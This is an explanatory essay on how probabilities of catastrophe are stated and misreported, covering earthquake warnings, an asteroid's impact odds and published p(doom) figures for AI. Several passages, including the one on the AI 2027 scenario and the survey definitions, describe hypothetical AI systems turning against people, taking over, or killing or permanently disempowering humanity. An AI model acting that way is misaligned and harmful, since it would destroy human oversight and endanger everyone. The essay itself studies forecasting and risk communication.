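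Goltz seems right about cheap precautions such as storing water, but Wang's objection is stronger when the precaution is evacuating a city. Even at 1%, the top of the council's range, no great earthquake would follow 99 of every 100 such warnings. California had issued about ten advisories of this general kind over three decades. If each had carried a 1% chance of the earthquake it warned about, there would have been about a 90% chance that none of those earthquakes happened. Officials who issue such warnings need to tell people in advance that usually no earthquake follows.

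### L'Aquila

The authorities in L'Aquila lost people's trust by reassuring them. Small earthquakes had been shaking the town since January 2009, and at the end of March the authorities held a news conference to calm residents. One official said that, according to scientists, there was "no danger, because there is an ongoing discharge of energy".

This is wrong, because small earthquakes raise the chance of a large one. Late on 5 April a magnitude 3.9 earthquake hit the town, and the deadly magnitude 6.3 earthquake followed a few hours later. Lin describes a man who persuaded his frightened family to stay at home that night because of what officials had said. His wife and nine-year-old daughter died when their apartment building collapsed.

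Prosecutors charged the official and six members of a government advisory commission with manslaughter, partly over how they had handled the weeks before the earthquake. A court convicted all seven. An appeal court overturned the six commissioners' convictions but upheld the official's, although he did not go to prison.

An accurate statement would have said that a large earthquake was still unlikely but more likely than usual. Many families would probably still have stayed indoors, but they could have made the decision themselves, and people who felt safer sleeping in their cars wouldn't have had an official telling them there was nothing to fear. By treating a small probability as zero, the official made a prediction, just as Browning had.

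### Why an asteroid's probability rises before it falls

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024 and almost immediately identified a possible collision with the Earth on 22 December 2032. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, report that the chance of a collision passed 1% in late January and peaked at 3% in February. For about a week during this period, a full moon prevented new observations. Some of the world's largest telescopes then tracked the asteroid in the second half of February, and the chance of a collision in 2032 fell to nothing.

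The chance of an impact can rise and then collapse without any astronomer making a mistake, although to someone following the news it looks like experts grew increasingly worried and then changed their minds. Early observations leave a wide range of possible paths, of which the Earth takes up a small part. As the range narrows, the Earth takes up a bigger share of it for as long as it stays inside, so the chance rises. Usually the range eventually narrows so much that the Earth falls outside it, and the chance collapses.

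The asteroid's possible collision with the Moon on the same day makes a good worked example. Astronomers measured where the asteroid might pass along a line, on which the Moon covered a strip about 2,600 km wide. In 2025 their best estimate was 8,500 km from the nearest edge of the strip, with a standard error of 23,000 km. A normal distribution with these values gives a 4% chance of a hit, which matches the published figure. Suppose that better observations had reduced the error without moving the best estimate at all:

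| Standard error | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|
| 23,000 km | 4% |
| 11,500 km | 6% |
| 5,750 km | 4% |
| 2,875 km | 0.15% |

The chance would have risen by half before it fell, although the asteroid's most likely path stayed the same. In reality, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues used the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 to cut the error to 720 km (*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, 2026). The new best estimate was about 20,000 km from the strip, so the asteroid will miss the Moon. They also ruled out any collision with the Earth over the next 100 years. Telescopes on the ground couldn't have seen the asteroid again until 2028, so without the space telescope the estimate would have stayed at 4% for two more years.

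A rise from 1% to 3% is also no reason to expect a further rise, because the 3% should already include any change that forecasters expect on average. Out of 100 asteroids that each have a 3% chance of hitting, about three will end up at 100% and 97 at zero, so the average is still 3%. By the same reasoning, an asteroid at 1% has at most a one in three chance of ever reaching 3%.

### How people judge forecasters afterwards

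Experiments suggest that many people read a change in a probability as the start of a trend. In *Revising Probability Estimates* (2016), Maglio and Polman gave people the same final probability but varied the earlier estimate. An event felt closer when its probability had risen from 20% to 30% than when it had fallen from 40% to 30%, and this affected what people did about it. In *Forecasting Forecasts* (2015), Hohle and Teigen found that people expected the next revision to go in the same direction as the last one.

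People who take a higher probability to mean that the danger has grown are sometimes right. The chance of an earthquake on a fault that builds up strain, for example, rises every year. But they are mistaken when the number has changed because of new evidence, as with an asteroid, or because of rounding and a new method, as at Nankai. Whoever publishes a new figure can help by saying what caused the change.

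Repeated false alarms can reduce trust, though perhaps less than officials fear. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had people decide each night whether to treat a town's roads for ice. People trusted and followed the advice less when it had produced many false alarms. Modestly reducing false alarms made little difference, but adding the probability of freezing improved people's decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

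The effect also seems to exist outside the laboratory. Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), found that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas with a higher recent rate of false alarms. They could not assign false alarms at random, so other differences between the areas may have contributed. Ice and tornado warnings are frequent enough for people to learn from experience how reliable they are, unlike warnings about a catastrophe that has never happened.

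Forecasters also lose credibility when something they called unlikely happens. An event given a 20% chance should happen one time in five, but people often treat the forecast as an error when it does. Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (2019), compared forecasts in words, in numbers and in a mixture of both. Forecasters lost the least credibility when they used only numbers, whether a single figure or a range. This counts against the advice to print "unlikely" beside the percentage. The word may help readers understand the forecast beforehand, but afterwards people seem to remember the word rather than the number, and "unlikely" sounds more like a promise that the event won't happen.

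### AI 2027

The best-known AI scenario that names dates despite the risk is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI systems could take over programmers' work and then AI research itself in 2027. In one of its two endings, the AI systems later kill nearly everyone.

The title AI 2027 leaves out several qualifications. A scenario is not quite a dated prediction, since any story with so many details is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for the events described, which is different from thinking that they would probably happen by then. Kokotajlo's own median was 2028 when the scenario came out, and some of his co-authors expected it to take longer.

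Early in 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of their less numerical predictions were roughly on track. At a steady 65%, events the scenario places two years after publication would happen after about three. Readers can use this to update the dates or to argue that the authors graded themselves too kindly, which they couldn't do if they had only a "20% chance of doom".

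However, the grades cover only the early part of the scenario. They measure how fast AI systems improved in 2025, not whether such systems would turn against people. Someone could accept every date in the scenario and still expect the other ending. The pace measured in 2025 is also a poor guide to later years if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, as the scenario assumes.

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have moved both earlier and later since it was published. When the authors' new model gave later dates at the end of 2025, *The Guardian* ran a headline saying that an AI expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The authors objected that some coverage had misreported both their old and new views. Part of the problem was that reporters took the 2027 in the title as the starting point, which made the change look bigger than it was.

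"Delayed" also suggests that the authors were certain of the catastrophe and had only changed its date. In the formula *q* × *F(t)*, they had changed *F*, their view of when powerful AI would arrive. This lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, but it needn't change *q*, the chance that one ever happens. If people use the extra years to make AI systems safer, *q* may fall too, but a new date doesn't show whether the authors expect that.

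## How the probability of an AI catastrophe is stated

*AI 2027* is a long document that describes what it forecasts and when. The warnings about AI that reached a mass audience in September 2026 were mostly posts of a few sentences on X. Readers had to work out what event the writers meant, by when, and under what conditions.

### Two posts on X

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post had about 24 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it.

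Coxon's sentence gives no probability, since "could" fits a chance of one in a thousand as well as one in two. He was also describing what other people believe. His time frame is slightly unclear, because some people think the decade ends in December 2029 and others in December 2030.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," according to International Business Times. "It" refers to the death of all humans, and "the next decade" most naturally means the ten years to September 2036. The figure is only a lower limit, so his estimate could be 11% or 60%.

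Hubinger probably meant that there is a 10% chance that AI will kill all humans, and most readers understood him that way. Read literally, though, his "it" refers to the claim that AI "could" kill all humans, which would make 10% the chance that AI becomes *able* to do so.

He also wrote that today's chatbots pose little risk of extinction. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, which might arise once AI systems start building better AI systems. As he wrote it, the 10% is an overall probability that already allows for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence in the next ten years.

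### How news reports changed the numbers

Many reports conflated the two posts. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives Hubinger's ten-year period correctly in the article, but the summary at the top says Anthropic researchers estimate a more than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's post accurately but a few paragraphs later describes it as the chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* opens with extinction "within the decade" and then gives Hubinger's ten-year period.

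This sounds like a small slip, but it changes the danger a lot. If the yearly chance is constant, a total of 10% over *n* years means a yearly chance of 1 − 0.9^(1/*n*):

| A 10% chance of extinction by | Years from September 2026 | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| September 2036 | 10 | 1.05% |
| End of 2030 | 4.3 | 2.4% |
| End of 2029 | 3.3 | 3.1% |

The mistaken version implies a yearly chance of 2.4%, or about 22% over the full ten years, which is more than double Hubinger's minimum of 10%. If that 10% were spread evenly over the ten years, only about 4.4% would fall before the end of 2030.

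Hubinger presumably doesn't think the danger is spread evenly over the ten years, because he expects it to come from systems that don't exist yet. If the danger began only in 2029 and stayed constant, the chance of a catastrophe before the end of 2030 would be about 2.7%. His ten-year figure isn't enough to work out how likely he thinks a catastrophe is in the next four years.

Some reports kept the ten-year window but changed other details. L'Express, a French-language newspaper in Canada, attributed the 10% chance to Coxon, who had given no number. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped "more than", and the article's summary added that the danger applied "without proper safeguards".

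Hubinger's post had no such condition, and adding one changes what the number means. Suppose the world has an even chance of adopting proper safeguards, which would cut the risk to 2%. For the overall risk to be 10%, the risk *without* safeguards would have to be 18%. A reader of Maxwell's version would therefore underestimate the danger without safeguards, and might also conclude that there was no danger with them.

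The full headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* was accurate and complete, including the period ("in the next 10 years") and the source, an Anthropic safety researcher. Lack of space therefore doesn't explain the mistakes in other headlines.

### Hinton, Amodei and p(doom)

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, supported Hubinger's figure on the BBC programme *Newsnight* that week. Asked about a one in ten chance of extinction over ten years, he said it "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. This is weaker than offering 10% as his own estimate, since someone who thinks the chance is 5% might well say the same about 10%. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* nevertheless reported Hinton as saying that "there is a 10 per cent chance".

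Scribner reports that a month earlier Hinton had given CNN a range of 10–20%, but does not give a time period for it. If both figures refer to extinction and the CNN range covers all future time, at least half of the danger Hinton sees falls within the next ten years. That is possible, but it seems more likely that he meant slightly different things each time. He told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

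CNN's question was about p(doom), the field's term for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Scribner explains that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Most published figures come with no indication of which of these the person meant.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10–25%. International Business Times describes this as his estimate for "civilizational catastrophe" and Scribner as his estimate for a "catastrophic outcome". Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction and includes the same range in a table of p(doom) figures. A reader relying only on the table would think Amodei gives human extinction at least a 10% chance, though he may think most such catastrophes would leave survivors.

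Shendruk's table also lists Elon Musk's estimate as 10–30% and that of Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, as more than 80%. Sam Altman of OpenAI is listed at "more than 0%", which excludes only a probability of zero. None of these entries specifies a time period.

Hubinger's claim is about extinction within ten years, Amodei's is about a broader event with no time limit, and the best-known claim from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky depends on someone building superhuman AI. International Business Times nevertheless calls their figures and Hinton's "different numbers on the same claim". Ranking these four people from least to most worried by their percentages could easily put them in the wrong order.

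Later in September, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour by AI systems, published interviews with current and former employees of AI companies that included more estimates without a time window. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high.

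Some researchers avoid numbers. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). His statement describes the event more precisely than most p(doom) figures do, but "meaningful" could mean 1% or 30%, and "very near term" could mean one year or five.

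### What counts as a catastrophe

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived. An argument that AI would cause extinction therefore has to explain what would kill the survivors, including people in remote places who don't depend on the systems that collapsed.

The textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk "catastrophic" when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population but humanity could recover, and "existential" when humanity could never recover its potential. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would be existential in this sense even if it killed nobody.

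Other researchers count much smaller events as catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered the same questions over several rounds. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. For 18 of 24 separate AI risks, the experts put the chance of reaching this level between 2025 and 2030 at more than 10% if the world carried on as usual.

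NDTV presented this result as a less alarming estimate than Hinton's, and reduced it to a single 10% chance of catastrophic harm. But the experts were asked about a lower threshold for catastrophe, a million deaths, and Hinton wasn't, so the result doesn't show that they are less worried than he is. They also gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance each of reaching that threshold. According to a chart that Scribner reproduces, the highest was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities, so the chance that at least one of the 24 risks reaches the threshold must be at least that high.

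Scribner placed this chart under the question of how AI would "kill us all". A reader could easily mistake 21.5% for the chance of extinction by 2030, but the figure also includes very expensive cyberattacks that kill nobody.

### The survey of AI researchers

The largest surveys on this subject come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, reports the latest answers, collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian news site, AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less there.

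For the general question, researchers estimated how likely it was that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity or cause a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. About a quarter said 25% or more.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the median had been 5% and the mean 16.2%. The median has since doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so if many researchers choose either 5% or 10%, a small shift from one to the other can double the median.

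The general question has no time limit. A 10% chance would be about 1.05% a year over ten years, 0.1% a year over a century, and 0.01% a year over a thousand years. The answers don't show which period a researcher had in mind.

AI Impacts also asks versions of the question with different wording, and the 2023 survey gives some idea of how much a time limit matters. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the answers to the three versions were:

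| Version of the question in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, "within the next 100 years" | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

Adding a 100-year limit hardly changed the answers. The researchers may have thought that a catastrophe would come this century if it came at all, had roughly a lifetime in mind even when the question gave no limit, or paid little attention to the limit. A ten-year limit would have been a better test, because few people could treat it as the same as having no limit.

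The answers to the third version were higher than the answers to the first, which is a reason not to read too much into any of these numbers. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the third probability can't be higher than the first. Naming a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

For the 2024 survey, Portfolio reports a mean of 18.2% across all three versions combined, almost the same as for the general question alone. The wording may still have affected the answers, because an average can hide differences between versions. In 2023, the two other versions were five points apart, but their average of about 17% was close to the general question's 16.2%.

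*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the general question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. AI researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The models' agreement is weak evidence for 10%, since they were trained on much of the same text, in which 10% is a popular answer.

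### The panel of May and June 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the 2022 tournament, now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its latest questions about AI disasters, which the panel answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026, specify an event, a time window and a condition. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (FRI, 2026) defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period, or more than 800 million people. FRI asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe if progress up to 2030 was slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and how likely if progress was rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

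| Median expert's probability | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

FRI summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for the risk of a catastrophe by 2050 or by 2100, but the risk of one by 2030 increases more than twelvefold.

The later rows include the earlier ones, so finding the yearly danger between 2031 and 2050 means removing the futures in which the catastrophe has already happened. With P₁ for the probability at the start of a period, P₂ for the probability at the end and *n* for the years between,

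yearly chance = 1 − [(1 − P₂) / (1 − P₁)]^(1/*n*)

If progress is rapid, this gives 1 − (0.95/0.99)^(1/20), or about 0.21% a year, for 2031 to 2050. Taking each window to close at the end of its last year, the other periods work out as follows:

| Period | Yearly chance if progress is slow | Yearly chance if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.05% | 0.21% |
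| 2051 to 2100 | 0.02% | 0.11% |

Each row of FRI's results gives the median answer for one date, so different people may have given the middle answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The medians therefore don't show whether experts expect the danger to halve after 2050. They might expect that, since by then people could have learned to control AI or already lost control of it.

Suppose a panel has three members, whose forecasts for rapid progress are:

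| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly, 2031 to 2050 | Yearly, 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 5% | 20% | 0.21% | 0.34% |
| Ben | 0.5% | 3% | 10% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| Chloe | 5% | 6% | 9% | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| Median forecast | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

All three think the yearly danger will be higher after 2050, yet the medians, which match FRI's, make it appear to halve. To learn whether experts expect the danger to fall, FRI would have to calculate each person's yearly chances before taking the medians.

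To estimate how much of this century's total risk of catastrophe comes from AI, FRI divided each expert's figure for AI by the same expert's figure for all causes and took the median. The result was 67% if AI progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

A median also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

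FRI also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050. FRI then asked when it would happen, *supposing that it happens*, and the experts gave even odds that it would be by 2035. The first answer corresponds to *q*, the chance of the event, and the second to *F(t)*, its timing. Multiplying them gives roughly a 31% chance by 2035, though the product of two medians is only a guide.

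By the autumn of 2026 a reader could have come across at least four versions of "10%" for an AI catastrophe:

| Whose figure | Event | Window | Condition | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger ("more than 10%") | All humans die | Ten years | None stated | Over 1.05% |
| AI Impacts, median researcher | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None stated | Unknown |
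| FRI, median expert | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | To 2100 | Rapid progress by 2030 | 0.14% |
| Delphi study, for each of 18 risks ("more than 10%") | Harm such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2025 to 2030 | Business as usual | Over 2.1% |

Each definition includes outcomes that the other excludes. A takeover in which AI systems permanently disempowered everyone but killed few people would meet AI Impacts' definition but not FRI's. A plague that killed a billion people would meet FRI's, but not AI Impacts' if the survivors recovered.

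### If anyone builds it

A forecaster who has no idea when superhuman AI will arrive may still have a firm view about what would happen next. Such a person can tie the probability to a milestone instead of a date. To get from there to an overall probability, they need the chance that people reach the milestone:

P(catastrophe) = P(superhuman AI is built) × P(catastrophe | superhuman AI is built)

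This probability covers only catastrophes caused by superhuman AI. Someone who also worries about terrorists using weaker systems to make a virus would have to add that risk separately. The chance of a catastrophe within ten years includes only cases in which both the milestone and the catastrophe happen within that time.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put their claim in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. International Business Times gives the argument as "everyone dies" if labs build superhuman AI with present methods. The claimed probability of catastrophe if such an AI is built is therefore close to 100%, but the title contains no date and no estimate of how likely anyone is to build it. Similarly, someone could know that a magnitude 8 earthquake would destroy a certain bridge without knowing when the earthquake will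 come.

Shendruk's table lists Yudkowsky's p(doom) as more than 95%, without any condition. To get that figure from the book's claim, he would also have to be at least 95% sure that somebody will build superhuman AI with present methods. Another reader could accept the title's claim, give governments a 30% chance of permanently preventing this, and have a p(doom) of 70%. Soares made an unconditional claim when he told Scripps News that he thought extinction was "the most likely outcome".

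Several quite different views can produce the same 10% over ten years:

| Chance that superhuman AI is built within ten years | Chance that it then causes extinction within the same period | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 90% | 11% | 10% |

The first person would see little point in safety research that doesn't change the basic methods, and would mostly try to stop anyone from building the system. The third thinks superhuman AI is almost certainly coming and would rather work on reducing the 11%. They agree today, but if a company announced a superhuman system tomorrow and both believed it, the first would expect everyone to die and the third would still expect people to survive. Hubinger doesn't say in his post which of these views is closest to his own.

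A forecaster also has to define the milestone carefully. AI Impacts asked researchers when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and their combined answer was 2042. When it asked the same about machines being able to fully automate every *occupation*, the answer was 2098, even though an occupation is made up of tasks. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of catastrophe once AI can do everything humans can. Multiplying this by the even chance of reaching the milestone gives a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI that reaches it by 2042 on the first set of answers, or by 2098 on the second.

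Other conditions concern what people do about the danger. When organisers of an event at Harvard adapted the AI Impacts question for their audience, they added the condition that AI development continues "unimpeded". The audience's median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists the added condition as one possible reason for the difference. But people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried than most, and the survey had no group that saw the original wording, so it can't show how much the condition mattered.

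FRI's figures for slow and rapid progress also need to be weighted by the probability of each scenario before they give a single probability. FRI had earlier asked experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match, as a reader's comment under *Introducing LEAP* recounts. Their answer of 23% appeared to be the probability they gave to rapid progress by 2030, but it was a forecast of the panel's opinion. FRI corrected its report after critics pointed this out.

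The difference matters because an expert could be certain that progress will fall short of the rapid scenario and still expect 23% of colleagues to choose it as the closest match. Multiplying 23% by the 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 would then include a danger that this expert doesn't believe in.

Claims tied to a milestone are also hard to prove wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim will never be tested if nobody builds superhuman AI. If somebody does build it and everyone is alive a year later, Yudkowsky and Soares could say that the disaster is still to come. They could fix this second problem without predicting when the milestone will arrive, by adding a time limit that starts at the milestone, as in "everyone will be dead within ten years of the first superhuman AI".

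## Whether AI risk probabilities inform or mislead the public and policymakers

Hubinger's post put the probability that all humans will die within ten years at "more than 10%". The event and the time frame are specific, but a government still has to decide whether the estimate is reliable enough to act on. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no estimate of this kind is reliable enough. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the essay in 2024 and reissued it in October 2026, when p(doom) had reached a mass audience.

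Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is narrower than their title suggests. In a preface to the reissue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that they don't think forecasters mean to mislead anyone, and that numbers usually improve a forecast. Narayanan also advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts. They worry about governments relying on probabilities of extinction from AI, often called p(doom). Most published percentages come from a tested method, so people assume that p(doom) does too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it needs evidence, just as people would ask for evidence if the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years.

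They consider three ways a forecaster could answer a sceptic: by counting past cases, deducing the probability from a theory, or pointing to a record of accurate forecasts.

### Counting past cases

A car insurer estimates risk by counting accidents among similar drivers. Choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a comparison group is harder in politics. When Greece nearly left the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have compared it with failed negotiations, countries leaving treaties or forced changes of currency. For extinction from AI, people have used comparisons with extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

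Molly Hickman, then at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied directly in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that forecasts can be useful without a clear reference class, and describes the forecasts made before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In December 2021, Metaculus asked its users whether Russia would invade before 2023. They put the probability at 34% by 15 December, the same day the magazine *Foreign Policy* said an attack was probably not coming. Their forecast rose to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine".

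The users did well, and a reader could follow their changing view much more easily than a pile of conflicting articles. But they could watch Russian troops gathering at the border, they had a precedent in Russia's 2014 seizure of Crimea, and they learned the outcome within eleven weeks. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no comparable warning sign, or at least don't agree on what it would be. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that nobody can get the probability by counting past cases.

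### Deducing the probability from a theory

In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes says he has exactly a two in three chance of catching a suspect. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Holmes can predict everything else about the man's behaviour, so the only uncertainty is which bust holds the jewel.

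Asteroids are the closest real case Narayanan and Kapoor can find among threats to humanity. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extrapolate to larger impacts that no one has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact it would take to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

No theory of this kind connects AI research to extinction. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain and making further assumptions about the brain. Even a correct estimate would only help predict when such AI might arrive, not whether people would keep control of it.

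Carlsmith tries to deduce the risk by multiplying the probabilities of six steps. The multiplication is sound, but he still had to judge the chance of each step. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a careful forecaster must also allow for the chance that the model itself is wrong, which no model can supply. This is true of every risk estimate. Ord and colleagues had to guess how often physicists' safety arguments fail, but correcting for those failures was still worthwhile. The guess matters more for AI because there is so little other evidence.

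### Trusting the forecaster

A forecaster with neither past cases nor a theory can still ask people to trust an estimate because the forecaster's earlier ones were usually right. Narayanan and Kapoor first point out that the supposedly trustworthy forecasters disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. The participants' written reasons included few quantitative models and a lot of speculation, such as the idea that an AI system might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

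A good record on other questions doesn't settle who is right. Someone who has called many elections correctly has not shown any skill at predicting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor also use a thought experiment to show how hard it is to catch a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. Forecaster F always reports the true chance of an event. Forecaster G does too, except that G never reports anything below 1%. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, showing that F is better would take about 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect G's exaggeration.

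That is too strong, because an examiner could ignore the overall score and look only at the events to which G gave 1%. Their true chances average 0.5%, so out of 2,000 such events about 10 would happen instead of the 20 that G's forecasts imply, and luck would rarely produce so large a gap. G would need to make about 200,000 forecasts in total to reach 2,000 of these events. Examiners could therefore catch someone who exaggerates the danger of engine failures or house fires, which are common enough to count, but not someone who exaggerates only the danger of extinction.

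Hickman suggests testing people's predictions of what AI will do in the next few years. Someone who is repeatedly surprised by the pace of progress deserves less trust when they dismiss AI as hype. This is fair, but FRI found no meaningful relationship in its tournament between forecasters' accuracy on early questions and their estimates of the long-term risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and within the AI safety community a high p(doom) can signal commitment. An unsure forecaster also has a reason to give a high estimate, because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes underestimates of rare events.

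They deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions one such reason, that people who choose a career in AI may be those who think its dangers are easier to solve. Nobody has measured either bias, so it is hard to say whether the published figures are too high or too low.

### Deciding without a number

A government can't avoid the question by ignoring the estimates. Huw Price, the philosopher who wrote *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that people who have to make a choice must work with rough and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Let *C* be the cost of a precaution, *L* the loss in a catastrophe, *p* its probability and *r* the share of the danger that the precaution would remove. The precaution is worth its cost if

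*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

so a government that rejects it on grounds of cost is acting as if *p* were below *C* / (*rL*). Suppose the precaution costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the danger, and the government values the loss at $100 trillion, which is roughly what the world economy produces in a year. Rejecting the precaution then makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is below 0.1%. The ministers may never have discussed a probability, but their decision depends on one.

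The formula's second unknown is *r*, how much a policy would change the danger. A reader commenting under the 2024 essay pointed out that policymakers need to know this and can't learn it from p(doom). If *r* is as uncertain as *p*, the government would be unsure what to do even with a perfect estimate of the danger.

Leaving out the probability can also hide a disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and Hickman objects that "negligible" means different things to different people. One official might use it for a risk of one in 1,000 and another for one in a billion.

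Numbers also make it easier to catch mistakes, including one of Hickman's own. She imagines someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and the chance of a cyberattack in which AI helps to shut down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, she writes, this person might raise the first estimate to one in 1,000. But a 1% chance of raising the estimate to one in 1,000 means that today's estimate should be at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. Either the original figure was too low or the planned reaction is too strong. Nobody could have noticed this inconsistency if the person had only moved from "almost impossible" to "very unlikely".

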